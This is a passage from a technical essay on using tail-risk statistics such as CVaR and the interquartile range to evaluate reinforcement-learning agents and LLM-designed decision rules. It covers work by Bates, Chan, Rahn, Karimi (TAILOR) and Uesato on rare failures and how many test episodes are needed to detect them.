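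An appendix partly explains this. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward usually kept the attacker among the user machines. The attacker gained privileged access to enterprise machines 1.31 times per episode, compared with 21.80 times under the standard reward. But it disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward. Under the sparse positive reward, an agent that has let the attacker out of the user group earns zero whether or not the server goes down, so it has little reason to limit the damage. The explanation is incomplete, because agents trained on the sparse positive-negative reward, which does penalise disruption of the server, suffered 2.56 disruptions per episode, yet their worst episodes scored slightly better.

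The tail of the score doesn't show these disruptions directly, because a user's laptop and the operational server each count as one node. The simulator's standard reward subtracts 10 points for a disruption. Under that reward, the sparse positive agents have a better median than the standard agents (−0.97 per step against −1.09) but a worse mean (−1.37 against −0.99), which suggests that a minority of their episodes go very badly. A designer who sets a realistic penalty for the worst event may therefore find the problem from the mean, without any tail statistic.

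Bates and colleagues did not revise any reward in response to the bad episodes. They suggest that these episodes may reflect too little exploration during training, which better algorithm settings might fix. They also suggest that the surest way to protect the server may be to sacrifice the enterprise machines, which they consider unacceptable in practice. They tested variants of the sparse positive reward, but the purpose was to find out whether its success depended on using positive numbers. The study therefore shows that a tail statistic can change which reward looks best, but not whether seeing that statistic helps a designer write a better reward.

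### Reliability over training time

Bates and colleagues took their risk and reliability measures from *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019). Chan and colleagues measured variation over training time, across training runs and across the episodes of one finished agent. For each, they proposed a measure of spread and at least one of risk.

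Spread is the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Risk is CVaR, the average within the lower tail. Three invented training runs illustrate the measures over time. Each run has six checkpoints, and y is the return at a checkpoint. The tail is the worst 20%, here the lowest of five values.

| | Wobble | Collapse | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns at the checkpoints | 90, 100, 90, 100, 90, 100 | 90, 95, 100, 40, 95, 100 | 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 |
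| Spread over time: IQR of (y − previous y) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Short-term risk: CVaR of (y − previous y) | −10 | −60 | −10 |
| Long-term risk: CVaR of (y − highest y so far) | −10 | −60 | −50 |

Spread over time is the IQR of the changes between checkpoints. It uses changes instead of returns so that steady improvement doesn't count as instability. It flags only the wobbling run, which is harmless, and gives the other two the best possible score, 0. The collapsing run scores 0 because its five changes are 5, 5, −60, 55 and 5, and the IQR ignores both extremes. Short-term risk detects the collapse but barely reflects the slide, because no single step of the slide is large. Long-term risk, the CVaR of the drawdown, detects both. GIFT penalises the same kind of fall in a portfolio.

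Of these three measures, Bates and colleagues report only the spread over time. In the version of Yawning Titan with decoys, that spread was more than 20 times as large for the two dense rewards as for any sparse one. The sparse negative reward had one of the lowest spreads, but its agents lost the most nodes, so a low spread doesn't show that a reward is good. A related paper, *Less is more?* (2025), computed the spread on a training curve averaged over 25 runs. Averaging shrinks the fluctuations to about a fifth if the runs fluctuate independently, and a 60-point collapse in one run lowers the average curve by only 2.4 points.

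As with Eureka, a bad result over time matters mainly if the designer deploys the last checkpoint instead of the best one. It also matters if the agent learns while doing real work.

### A bad tail across seeds or across episodes

The other measures describe agents after training. In the next invented example, a designer trains five agents under each of two rewards, tests each agent for five episodes, and scores every episode with the same fixed metric. The tail is again the worst 20%.

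| | Reward P | Reward Q |
|---|---|---|
| Returns of agents 1 to 4 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 each | 100, 100, 100, 100, 0 each |
| Returns of agent 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 0 |
| Mean return | 80 | 80 |
| Spread across runs: IQR of the agents' means | 0 | 0 |
| Risk across runs: CVaR of the agents' means | 0 | 80 |
| Spread across episodes: IQR of one agent's returns, averaged over agents | 0 | 0 |
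| Risk across episodes: CVaR of one agent's returns, averaged over agents | 80 | 0 |

Reward P looks safe across episodes but disastrous across runs, while reward Q shows the reverse. The two rewards have the same mean and score the same on both measures of spread.

Under reward P, training sometimes fails, so the designer has to test each agent before use. The reward function may still need work, for instance if it gives too little guidance early in training, but four of the agents show that it can teach good behaviour. Under reward Q, training is consistent, but every agent fails in one episode out of five. The cause may be the reward function, a situation that training rarely covered, or bad luck in the environment, and the designer has to look at the failed episodes to find out which.

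Bates and colleagues report the risk across episodes but not across runs, and the episode figure can be low even when some runs go very badly. On the 50-node network with decoys, with the defender moving first, 23 of the 25 agents trained on the sparse positive reward were optimal and had no compromised nodes. The average over all 25 was 1.36 compromised nodes per step, so the other two agents must have averaged 17. The worst 5% of 25 runs is 1.25 runs, fewer than the two that went badly, so the risk across runs is at least 17 nodes. Yet the published figure for the worst 5% of episodes, averaged over the five network sizes, is 0.28, against a mean of 0.27. Even if the other four networks contributed nothing to that average, the figure for the 50-node network would be only about 1.4.

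That number makes sense only if Bates and colleagues computed the tail separately for each agent and then averaged, as in the last row of the table. An appendix on MiniCAGE refers to the worst 5% of "policies", which would mean agents, but pooling all the agents' episodes would have given at least 17 here. This averaged tail is a sensible measure for a security team that trains 25 agents and tests them all before use. But a team that trains one agent and deploys it has about a one-in-twelve chance of getting a defender that typically loses 17 machines, and neither published figure makes that clear.

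The study measures the spread across runs with the IQR, but as with reward P, the IQR would be 0 in this case. Bates and colleagues also standardise the runs' returns before taking the IQR, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the mean and standard deviation come from the same 25 runs, as the formula suggests, this removes the scale of the differences, so runs that return 1, 2 and 3 get the same IQR as runs that return 100, 200 and 300.

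Small differences in the published tails also deserve some caution. In one setting without decoys, the sparse positive reward scores better in its worst 5% of episodes (4.99) than on average (5.11), which is impossible if both figures describe the same episodes. An error of that size is much too small to explain the MiniCAGE reversal.

### What became of the 2019 measures

Chan and colleagues compared algorithms rather than rewards. They trained five algorithms 30 times each on simulated robot tasks and tested each finished agent for 30 episodes. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but both did relatively poorly on spread and risk across the finished agents' episodes. SAC was more reliable than TD3 during training, although their medians were similar. The rankings depend on particular versions of the algorithms and are now mostly of historical interest, but they were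 early evidence that an algorithm can perform well without being reliable.

Recent papers still use these measures, though often only some of them. *A2Perf* (2025), a benchmark of real-world tasks, uses nearly all of them, including CVaR across runs for training and CVaR across episodes for the finished agent. In epidemic control, *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks algorithms by spread, the two risks over time and median performance, and combines these ranks with epidemic-specific measures. For language model agents, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) similarly reports the minimum over seeds, the CVaR of the worst 20% and the share of runs that reach a threshold. All three papers use the statistics to evaluate agents or algorithms, not to guide the revision of a reward.

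### When one more update ruins the agent

A trained agent can do well in every test episode and still fail after a small change to its policy. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied this in simulated walking and running robots in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*. They took a saved agent, applied one more training update and measured the return. They then repeated this from the same saved agent with a different random batch of training data. The simulator and the agents' choices were deterministic, and every test began from the same state, so all the variation in returns came from the update.

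To describe the bad outcomes, Rahn and colleagues defined the left-tail probability:

LTP = P(0 ≤ Y < ½ × mode of Y).

Y is the return after one update, and the mode is its most common value, estimated with a histogram. The left-tail probability is the share of updates that leave the return below half the mode. Suppose 920 of 1,000 updates lead to a return of about 4,000 and the other 80 to about 500. The mode is about 4,000, so the 80 bad updates fall below half the mode and the left-tail probability is 8%. The mean is about 3,720. A second agent that returned about 3,720 after every update would have the same mean but a left-tail probability of zero.

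Rahn and colleagues found differences of this kind among 600 saved agents from three algorithms, with 1,000 separate updates per agent. Among agents with similar mean returns, the share of bad updates ranged from almost none to roughly one in ten. The failures were sudden. A walking robot, for example, moved almost exactly like its successful counterpart until it misstepped and fell. In one pair of hopping robots with similar returns, the fragile one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster, while the stable one hopped upright.

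Like the failure rate, the left-tail probability doesn't measure how bad the failures are. It can also mislead when failure is the usual outcome. If 600 of the 1,000 updates led to a return of about 500, the mode would be 500, the threshold would be 250 and the left-tail probability would be zero. A designer should read the left-tail probability together with the mean.

A high left-tail probability makes it risky to keep training the agent or to assume that a neighbouring checkpoint is as good as the one tested. It matters less for an agent that won't be updated again, although Rahn and colleagues suggest that a fragile agent may also cope badly with other disturbances after deployment. They also reduced this fragility without changing the reward function. Before and after each proposed training step, their procedure estimates the CVaR of returns after a further update, and it rejects the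 step if the CVaR falls too far. After only 40 steps, this had lowered the left-tail probability more than ordinary training did.

The procedure takes a lot of computation because every proposed step requires many trial updates and test episodes. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tested a method meant to need less, comparing it with CVaR rejection on four simulated robots. They measured the standard deviation of returns after an update instead of the left-tail probability. CVaR rejection reduced this standard deviation by 12% to 20% on three robots and increased it by 40% on the fourth. Their own method penalises situations where the agent's predicted returns include extreme values, whether high or low. Its best version reduced the standard deviation by about 75% on two robots, but increased it by 56% on the robot where CVaR rejection had also increased it. Because the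 standard deviation reflects unusually good updates as well as bad ones, these figures don't show how much the left tail shrank.

Other recent work makes random changes to the agent instead of applying the training update. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how large a change must be before half of 64 altered copies can no longer do the task. For language model agents, *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) aims to limit the probability that an altered agent's return falls more than a set amount below the mean. This is similar to the left-tail probability, but using a fixed drop from the mean avoids the problem with the mode.

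Rahn and colleagues compared agents trained on the same reward in each task, so their results don't show whether some reward functions produce more fragile agents than others. Bates and colleagues' 25 agents per reward would be a natural set on which to test this.

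## TAILOR, a design loop that scores the worst five per cent

Bates and colleagues measured the worst 5% of episodes after training, when nobody was going to revise the rewards. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) used the worst 5% during design. In their system, TAILOR, a language model writes a program, the system scores it by CVaR on a set of test cases, and the model revises the program to improve the score. This appears to be the closest published experiment to giving a reward designer a tail statistic. But TAILOR's programs are decision rules for computer systems, such as rules for which requests a server should accept, not reward functions, and no agent learns from them.

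### Subtracting the baseline case by case

The main example comes from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Requests to a language model arrive one at a time at a graphics processor (GPU), which handles them in batches of fixed capacity. Each request has a value, based on its length in tokens, and uses some of that capacity. A rule accepts or rejects each request before the number still to come is known, and the goal is to accept as much total value as possible. The baseline is the existing rule, first come, first served. A more selective rule can reject small requests to leave room for valuable ones, but if the stream ends early, that room goes unused.

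A low total can mean that the rule chose badly or that the stream contained little of value. Comparing it with the best possible total for that stream would show which, but computing the best total for thousands of streams takes too long for a design loop. TAILOR instead runs the new rule and the baseline on the same stream and subtracts one result from the other to get the paired difference.

| Type of stream | Share of streams | Value under baseline | Value under new rule | Paired difference |
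|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Medium | 5% | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Busy | 90% | 150 | 170 | +20 |

The mean rises from 141 to 157. The lowest 5% of totals all come from quiet streams, so the ordinary 5% CVaR is 20 under both rules and does not show any loss. The new rule loses 40 on the medium streams, which make up the worst 5% of the paired differences. TAILOR's score is the paired CVaR, the average of that worst 5%. Karimi and colleagues use values where lower is better, so their signs are the reverse of those used here, where a positive difference is a gain.

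### What the language model sees

After each test on the training cases, TAILOR gives the language model the paired CVaR. The model can probably access much more than this number, because TAILOR runs on Engram, a research framework that Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization*. An Engram agent writes code, runs a simulation, and can then read the logs and result files and write more code to analyse them. When it finishes, it leaves a summary for the next agent, which starts afresh.

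Engram's standard prompt tells the agent to ask, after every simulation, which cases are worst, and to concentrate on the worst-performing configuration if the score stops improving. The TAILOR paper does not say whether its agents received this prompt. If they did, even the agents trying to improve the mean had been told to look for bad cases.

The experiment therefore tests the effect of changing the goal more than that of revealing hidden information. In Eureka, however, a tail statistic would give the language model new information, because it cannot look up episodes.

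### Nine ways to choose an admission rule

Karimi and colleagues ran the design loop with different scores, keeping the language model (Claude Opus 5), framework, data and search budget the same. They ran five searches per score, trained on two days of Azure requests and tested the finished rules on five later days. They also tested the method from *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026), which adds deliberately hard cases to the training set but still scores by the mean. The table gives averages over five searches, except for the human-designed rule. Gains and losses are percentages of the baseline's average value.

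| Score used in the search | Average gain | Streams worse than baseline | Average change in worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 25.7% | 6.4% | −7.4% |
| Mean difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | −9.2% |
| Mean difference, with hard streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | −12.2% |
| RAISE | 35.5% | 7.4% | −8.6% |
| 5th percentile of value | 17.2% | 1.6% | +0.6% |
| 5th percentile of differences | 12.3% | 0.2% | +4.1% |
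| 1st percentile of differences | 8.7% | under 0.01% | +4.6% |
| Paired CVaR | 12.3% | under 0.01% | +6.0% |
| None (human-designed rule) | 6.2% | 0% | +2.4% |

(Counted as costs, the 5th percentile becomes the 95th, which is the name in the paper.)

Scoring the mean difference produced rules that gained 29.8% on average but did worse than first come, first served on 7.5% of streams. With paired CVaR, almost no streams did worse, and the worst 5% of differences still averaged a gain of 6%, but the average gain over all streams was less than half as large. A company that cared only about the total over many streams would reasonably prefer the mean score.

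The 5th percentile of differences had the same average gain as paired CVaR and a slightly weaker tail. With only five searches each, the gap between 4.1% and 6.0% could be partly luck. But the paired CVaR results were much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points in the worst 5%, against 2.3 for the percentile. Some of the percentile searches may have found rules with a good 5th percentile but poor results below it.

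The mean value and the mean difference rank all rules identically on a fixed set of streams, because the baseline's average is constant. The differences between the first two rows, about four points in average gain and two in the worst 5%, should therefore be due to chance in the searches. The gap between the mean difference and paired CVaR in the worst 5% is much larger, at 15 points.

Pairing also seems to help by itself. Scoring by the 5th percentile of differences left 0.2% of streams worse off, compared with 1.6% when scoring by the 5th percentile of value. But the comparison did not include an unpaired CVaR, so it doesn't show how much of the final result comes from pairing and how much from averaging the whole tail.

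### From forecasting to a limit on waiting

The rules that did well on the mean did poorly on short streams. In the example Karimi and colleagues give, the rule forecasts how many requests are still to come and holds capacity back for them. On a long stream, it can reject many small requests and still fill the batch. On a short one, the expected requests never arrive. Short streams were too few for these losses to outweigh the gains elsewhere, so holding capacity back still raised the mean.

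The rule designed for paired CVaR decides how selective to be from the number of requests it has already rejected and the remaining capacity, so it cannot keep rejecting low-value requests indefinitely. This resembles the human-designed rule in the table, which Zhou, Chakrabarty and Lukose published in 2008 and which also limits rejections. Changing the score thus led to a different strategy rather than just a more cautious threshold in the old one.

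### Hard cases, and the trouble with the single worst one

A designer might instead keep the mean and add more difficult cases to the training set. Two methods in the table do this, and neither removed the losses. RAISE was at a disadvantage because in this experiment it changed the value of requests but kept the length of each stream, while the losses fell mainly on short streams. The other method searched the real streams for difficult ones of any length. Its rules had the highest average gain of all, but they also did worse than the baseline on the most streams. A rule's losses on the added streams were still averaged with its other results, so gains on long streams could outweigh them.

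RAISE does help when test data differ from training data, which is the problem it was built for. Liu and colleagues trained bin-packing rules on one distribution of item sizes and tested them on five others. Wasted space averaged 1.95% with the search for hard cases and 3.60% without it.

In theory, RAISE looks for the rule with the best result on its worst case. In practice, Liu and colleagues score each rule by its mean result. They argue that using the minimum over a small, changing set of cases makes selection unstable, because one odd case can decide which rules survive. The argument is plausible, but their experiments removed other parts of the method and did not compare the minimum with the mean.

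Karimi and colleagues agree that isolated outliers can dominate the single worst difference, so they average over the worst 5% (the 5% CVaR). With 1,000 test cases, one outlier determines the minimum but has a weight of 1/50 in the 5% CVaR and 1/1,000 in the mean. This remedy needs a large test set, because with 20 cases or fewer the 5% CVaR is the minimum. RAISE starts with five cases, so switching it to a 5% CVaR without adding more would have brought back the instability.

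TAILOR compared paired CVaR with a worst-case score based on the largest gap from the optimum that a search tool could find. The tool works only on small problems. On larger problems, rules designed with the largest-gap score did much worse than those designed with paired CVaR in a matching task and about equally well in routing network traffic. In one packing task, the largest-gap rules fell behind the baseline in 11% of cases, against 0.08% for the paired CVaR rules. Doing well on the worst small problem may therefore not carry over to large ones, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the statistic from the effect of problem size.

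### When the tail score also raised the mean

In two other tasks, designing rules with paired CVaR instead of a mean score improved both the average and the worst 5% of differences, without the trade-off seen in GPU admission. The first task assigns virtual machines from Azure records to as few physical machines as possible. Rules designed with paired CVaR beat the baseline by 8.5% on average and by 4.9% in the worst 5%, compared with about 7.5% and 3.9% for rules designed with a mean score. The second task places servers close to their users. Paired CVaR produced an average gain of 7.8% and a gain of 0.57% in the worst 5%, while the mean score produced an average gain of 4.7% and a loss of 0.65% in the worst 5%.

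No other method could find a higher mean than a perfect search for the best mean, at least on that search's training cases. The searches that used the mean must therefore have missed better rules or overfitted their training cases. An imperfect search can benefit from a score that differs slightly from the designer's final goal, much as Singh and colleagues' agent gained fitness from a reward other than fitness.

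Cui and Niu (2026), in *CVaR-RMD*, found a similar pattern with a different design. Their language model also revises decision rules, but they rank the rules by the worst 10% of losses, without subtracting a baseline. They compared this with ranking by the mean loss, running 15 searches per method.

| Task | Mean loss, ranked by mean | Mean loss, ranked by CVaR | Worst 10%, ranked by mean | Worst 10%, ranked by CVaR |
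|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 6.56 | 6.31 | 9.88 | 9.29 |
| Vehicle routing | 7.20 | 7.08 | 11.04 | 10.41 |
| Factory scheduling | 5.95 | 5.96 | 9.26 | 8.81 |

The failure rate fell from 3.5% to 2.0% on larger problems that the search had not used. The gains are modest but consistent and suggest that pairing is not essential. All the rules in one round face the same cases, so a hard case at least affects all of them.

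Cui and Niu's system can also show the language model a record of each case in the tail, with the type and size of the problem, the random seeds, the loss and whether the program failed. This is close to what a reward designer would want to see. However, the comparison in the table concerns the ranking, so it does not show how much these records contributed.

### A bound on the distance from an unknown optimum

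A paired difference only compares the new rule with the baseline. A designer may care more about how far each rule falls short of the best possible result. A positive paired CVaR guarantees an improvement on that measure too, even though nobody has computed the best result.

Write V for the baseline's value on a stream, V′ for the new rule's value, O for the best possible value, and D for the paired difference V′ − V. Then

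V′ − O = (V − O) + D.

Take the 5% of streams on which the new rule falls furthest below the optimum. The average of V − O over these streams cannot be lower than the baseline's average over its own worst 5%, because no other 5% of streams has a lower average. For the same reason, the average of D over them cannot be lower than the paired CVaR. Adding the two gives

CVaR(V′ − O) ≥ CVaR(V − O) + CVaR(D).

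If CVaR(D) is positive, the new rule's worst shortfalls are smaller on average than the baseline's. For costs, the inequality is reversed and the property is called subadditivity. Percentiles don't have this property, as the two copies of agent A showed, so a good percentile of the differences doesn't guarantee the same result. A positive paired CVaR also guarantees a better mean, because the average of all the differences is at least as high as the average of the worst ones.

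The guarantee can greatly understate the improvement. Karimi and colleagues solved 28,000 small server-placement problems exactly. In its worst 5% of cases, the baseline cost an average of 2,173 units more than the optimum. For the five rules TAILOR designed, the bound guaranteed reductions of between 6 and 28 units, but the true reductions were between 1,685 and 2,157. The bound allows for the worst differences to fall on the same cases as the baseline's worst gaps, which evidently did not happen here.

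A positive paired CVaR is impossible if the baseline is already optimal in at least 5% of cases. No rule can do better in those cases, so the worst 5% of differences cannot average above zero. TAILOR checks for this before the search by comparing the baseline's result with a quickly computed bound on the optimum. It ruled out one scheduling task because the baseline reached the bound in 35.5% of cases.

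Many reward design tasks would fail the same check. Suppose agent A is the baseline, 100 is the highest possible return, and A always crashes from the same starting positions. A new agent that never crashes scores 200 more than A in 4% of cases and the same in the other 96%, so its paired CVaR is 0. An exact copy of A also has a paired CVaR of 0, yet the ordinary 5% CVaR is 100 for the new agent and −60 for the copy. The same problem arises whenever episodes can only succeed or fail and the baseline succeeds at least 5% of the time. A designer facing this problem could break ties by the mean, as Cui and Niu do, or use paired CVaR only to check that a revision has made nothing worse.

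### The 99% certificate

A rule might have a positive paired CVaR on the training cases by luck. After the search, TAILOR therefore fixes the rule and tests it on about 28,000 new cases. It then calculates a lower limit for the true paired CVaR that allows for rare losses missing from the sample. With that many cases and 99% confidence, the limit is approximately

0.82 × (average of the worst 4.1% of differences) − 0.18 × M,

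where M is the largest loss against the baseline that could ever occur. In effect, the calculation assumes that just under 1% of all cases are as bad as they could possibly be. If the limit is still above zero, TAILOR certifies the rule as better than the baseline both on average and in the tail of shortfalls from the optimum.

Karimi and colleagues certified 24 of 35 rules, five for each of seven tasks. All five passed in GPU admission, virtual machine packing and one other packing task. Four passed in traffic routing, three in server placement, two in matching and none in the remaining packing task. The virtual machine rules needed no confidence limit because they were tested on every case in a finite set, so the 99% figure applies only to the 19 rules certified among the other 30. It applies to each rule separately and only to the type of cases tested. If the workload changes, the certificate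 no longer holds.

Whether a program passes depends heavily on M. When all the data are available in advance, a program can compute both its own answer and the baseline's and return the better one, so M is zero. Two of the server-placement rules lacked this safeguard, and their M was 134,000. That probably explains why only three of the five passed, although all five had a positive paired CVaR in testing. A driving agent would also lack the safeguard, because it cannot undo a crash. With agent A's returns, where a crash subtracts 200 points, a certificate would require an average gain of about 44 points over the worst 4.1% of differences.

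Certificates can be chained, which would suit a loop that revises its own best result. If one rule is certified as an improvement on the baseline, and a second is certified as an improvement on the first, then the second also improves on the baseline, provided the cases and the size of the tail stay the same.

### What reward design would add

TAILOR can test a new rule as soon as the language model has written it, whereas a reward function can be tested only after an agent has been trained with it. One example in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* allows five rounds of ten candidates, with a million simulation steps for each, or 50 million steps in total. Running the trained agents on many test cases may take little computation by comparison, but the designer still gets only 50 scores to learn from, each based on one trained agent.

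Those scores would also be noisier. A GPU admission rule always makes the same decisions on the same stream, but in reward design the result also depends on the training seed, and an agent may behave differently in two episodes that start identically. Pairing can make this worse. Suppose the baseline and the candidate are two copies of agent A whose crashes are independent. The candidate crashes where the baseline doesn't in 3.84% of test cases, losing 200 points each time, so the paired CVaR is −154 even though the agents are identical.

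Using the same random numbers in both simulations would remove some of this noise. Averaging several episodes per test case before subtracting would remove more, but it would also make chance crashes harder to see. Neither change addresses luck in training, so the comparison would also need several agents trained on each reward function. TAILOR's result would carry over only if agents trained on different reward functions differed more than agents trained on the same one.

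As with any comparison of reward functions, the paired difference would need a fixed measure of fitness, and it would miss any harm outside that measure. TAILOR had a similar problem with running time. It rejected server-placement rules that were too slow on the training cases, but many of the surviving rules, including some with large improvements in the tail, exceeded the time limit on new cases.

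The language model's ability also matters. None of the 150 rules that the older model GPT-4o-mini wrote earned a certificate, whichever search framework it used. A tail score that helps a strong designer might therefore not help a weak one.

A reward designer also controls behaviour less directly than TAILOR's model does. TAILOR's model could fix the short streams by writing a limit on rejections into the rule. A reward designer can only make waiting less rewarding, train another agent and see whether it learned to wait less. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also found diminishing returns in later rounds, probably because language models mostly adjusted the weights of existing reward terms and seldom changed the structure. Adjusting a weight may be enough when a crash penalty is too small, but TAILOR's improvement in GPU admission came from a new strategy, which in reward design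 the agent would have to discover for itself.

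## How many episodes it takes to see a rare failure

TAILOR could check a finished rule on about 28,000 new cases because each case took few resources to run. Test episodes for a trained agent can take far more, and the main practical objection to tail statistics is that they need so many episodes.

### Small samples and clean records

Agent A, which crashes in 4% of episodes, gets through ten test episodes without a crash about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). If a designer tests 16 such candidates, as many as Eureka writes in one round, for ten episodes each, about 11 will show no crashes. A designer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash needs 74 episodes per agent.

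An agent that fails in 1% of episodes would get through 300 of them without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A designer who sees no failures in 300 episodes can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The 3/n rule requires a very large amount of testing when failures are very rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company that should deploy its car only if the car crashes less than once per 100 million miles, because one crash outweighs the benefit of that much good driving. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 300 million crash-free test miles to be 95% confident that the car meets this standard.

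Estimating CVaR takes even more data than estimating a failure rate, because CVaR depends on the few episodes in the tail. With 100 episodes, the 5% CVaR is the average of the five lowest returns. The table shows how the estimate for agent A varies from one test to the next. The true value is −60, and the ranges cover about 95% of tests or more.

| Test episodes | Episodes in the worst 5% | Range of the CVaR estimate |
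|---|---|---|
| 10 | less than one | 100 or −100 |
| 100 | 5 | −100 to 60 |
| 1,000 | 50 | −100 to −12 |
| 10,000 | 500 | −75 to −45 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | −65 to −55 |

Small samples also make the tail look better than it is. Agent A's estimated CVaR averages −44 with 100 episodes and +33 with ten. The error is upward because the threshold formula for CVaR takes the highest value over all thresholds b, and on a small sample the b that gives this value partly fits chance variation in that sample.

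### A lower limit for CVaR

A designer who wants a guarantee can calculate a lower limit for the true CVaR. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, give one that is easy to apply. Let n be the number of episodes and δ the accepted chance of error, and calculate

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The designer then takes the share ε of episodes with the highest returns and replaces each of those returns with the lowest possible return. The CVaR of this altered sample is a lower limit that the true CVaR meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ.

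The method assumes that the episodes are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the episodes the designer cares about, and that the designer knows the lowest possible return. It also requires δ to be at most 0.5. The designer does not need to know the highest possible return. The 2019 paper reversed these requirements, and *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected the mistake. An older limit by Brown (2007) loses less precision as the tail gets smaller, but it requires returns that vary continuously, and agent A's returns jump between 100 and −100. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still calls the 2019 limits the state of the art and derives them as a special case of a more general method.

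Suppose agent A crashes in exactly 4% of the test episodes, and the lowest possible return is −100. With 95% confidence, the lower limit on the CVaR is −60 − 4,000ε, or −100 if that is higher. With 1,000 episodes, ε is 3.9%, so the altered sample has nearly 8% crashes and the limit is −100, which the designer knew before any testing was the lowest the CVaR could be. The limit is still −100 with 10,000 episodes. It starts to rise only after about 15,000 episodes and reaches −76 with 100,000.

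A designer who knows more about the returns can bound the CVaR with far fewer episodes. If every crash returns −100 and every other episode returns 100, the crash rate determines the CVaR. With 400 crashes in 10,000 episodes, the designer can be 95% confident that the crash rate is below 4.34% and the CVaR is therefore above about −74. The general method needs roughly 100,000 episodes to give a similar bound.

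The general limit also depends heavily on the lowest possible return. If a crash never seen in testing could give a return of −1,000, the limit after 100,000 episodes falls from −76 to −145. Karimi and colleagues face the same difficulty with the largest possible loss in TAILOR's certificate.

Many researchers instead use the bootstrap. They repeatedly resample their own results with replacement and measure how much the statistic changes. Chan and colleagues use it to put intervals around their reliability rankings. The bootstrap doesn't require knowing the lowest possible return, but it can only draw on outcomes already in the sample. If ten episodes of agent A include no crash, every resample has a CVaR of 100, and the interval has zero width. Chan and colleagues also ask researchers to report the number of episodes per evaluation, which would at least give readers a reason to distrust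 such an interval.

### Why the winner looks too good

Choosing among candidates makes the error worse. Suppose all 16 candidates in a round are as good as agent A, each with a true 5% CVaR of −60. The designer tests each for 100 episodes and picks the one with the highest estimated CVaR. The winner will usually have crashed once or not at all, and its estimate will average about +60. Its mean return will also look too good, at about 98 instead of 92, but that six-point error is far less likely to mislead a reader than the 120-point error in CVaR.

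Here the mean and CVaR both depend only on the number of crashes, so CVaR is no worse than the mean at identifying the best candidate. But 100 episodes per candidate are too few for either statistic. If one of the 16 candidates crashes in 1% of episodes and the others in 4%, the safer candidate has fewer crashes than any other in only about 38% of searches. With 1,000 episodes per candidate, it would almost always have the fewest.

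The winner therefore needs test episodes that weren't used to choose it. A designer can test all 16 candidates briefly and spend most of the budget on the finalist. The alternative is to divide the 5% chance of error among the 16 candidates, so that the limit on the winner's failure rate still holds after selection. Each candidate then needs 574 episodes without a failure, instead of 300, to show a failure rate below 1%. If the designer uses the finalist's test episodes to revise the reward, each later finalist needs a new set.

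Choosing the best training round by its test results makes the failure rate look only slightly too low when the tests are large. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining simulated robot arms over many rounds, with 25,000 test episodes per task in each round. The researchers warn that their best-round figures may be optimistic because they picked the rounds from the test results. But the lowest failure rate was 2.07%, in round 16, and the rate in the final round, round 17, was 2.08%.

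### Testing where weaker agents failed

The figures so far assume that the designer draws test episodes at random. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether they could find failures faster by choosing the episodes. An agent that now fails once in 100,000 episodes failed much more often earlier in training, often in similar situations, so they used those earlier failures to predict which situations would make the finished agent fail.

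They tested the idea in two simulators. In the driving task, a car had to drive round a track without hitting a wall, and the track's shape varied between episodes. In the humanoid task, a jointed body had to stay standing from a given starting pose, and any fall counted as a catastrophic failure. For each task, they trained a neural network on records from the agent's training to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration.

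To search for a failure, their program drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. For the search, the table gives the median over five agents. The last two rows give how many episodes are needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time.

| Purpose | Random episodes | Chosen episodes |
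|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Uesato and colleagues trained the humanoid agent for fewer than 300,000 episodes. If a designer had then tested it on the same number of random episodes, the chance of seeing no fall would still have been more than 5%. Searching with a trained predictor instead of at random cut the time needed to find a fall from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

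A less resource-intensive method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the humanoid. It found no failures for one agent, probably because that agent had learned to handle those starting poses but not similar ones.

### Turning chosen tests into a failure rate

A failure rate from deliberately dangerous tests is far too high, so Uesato and colleagues correct it with importance weights:

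estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of W × C over all n tests.

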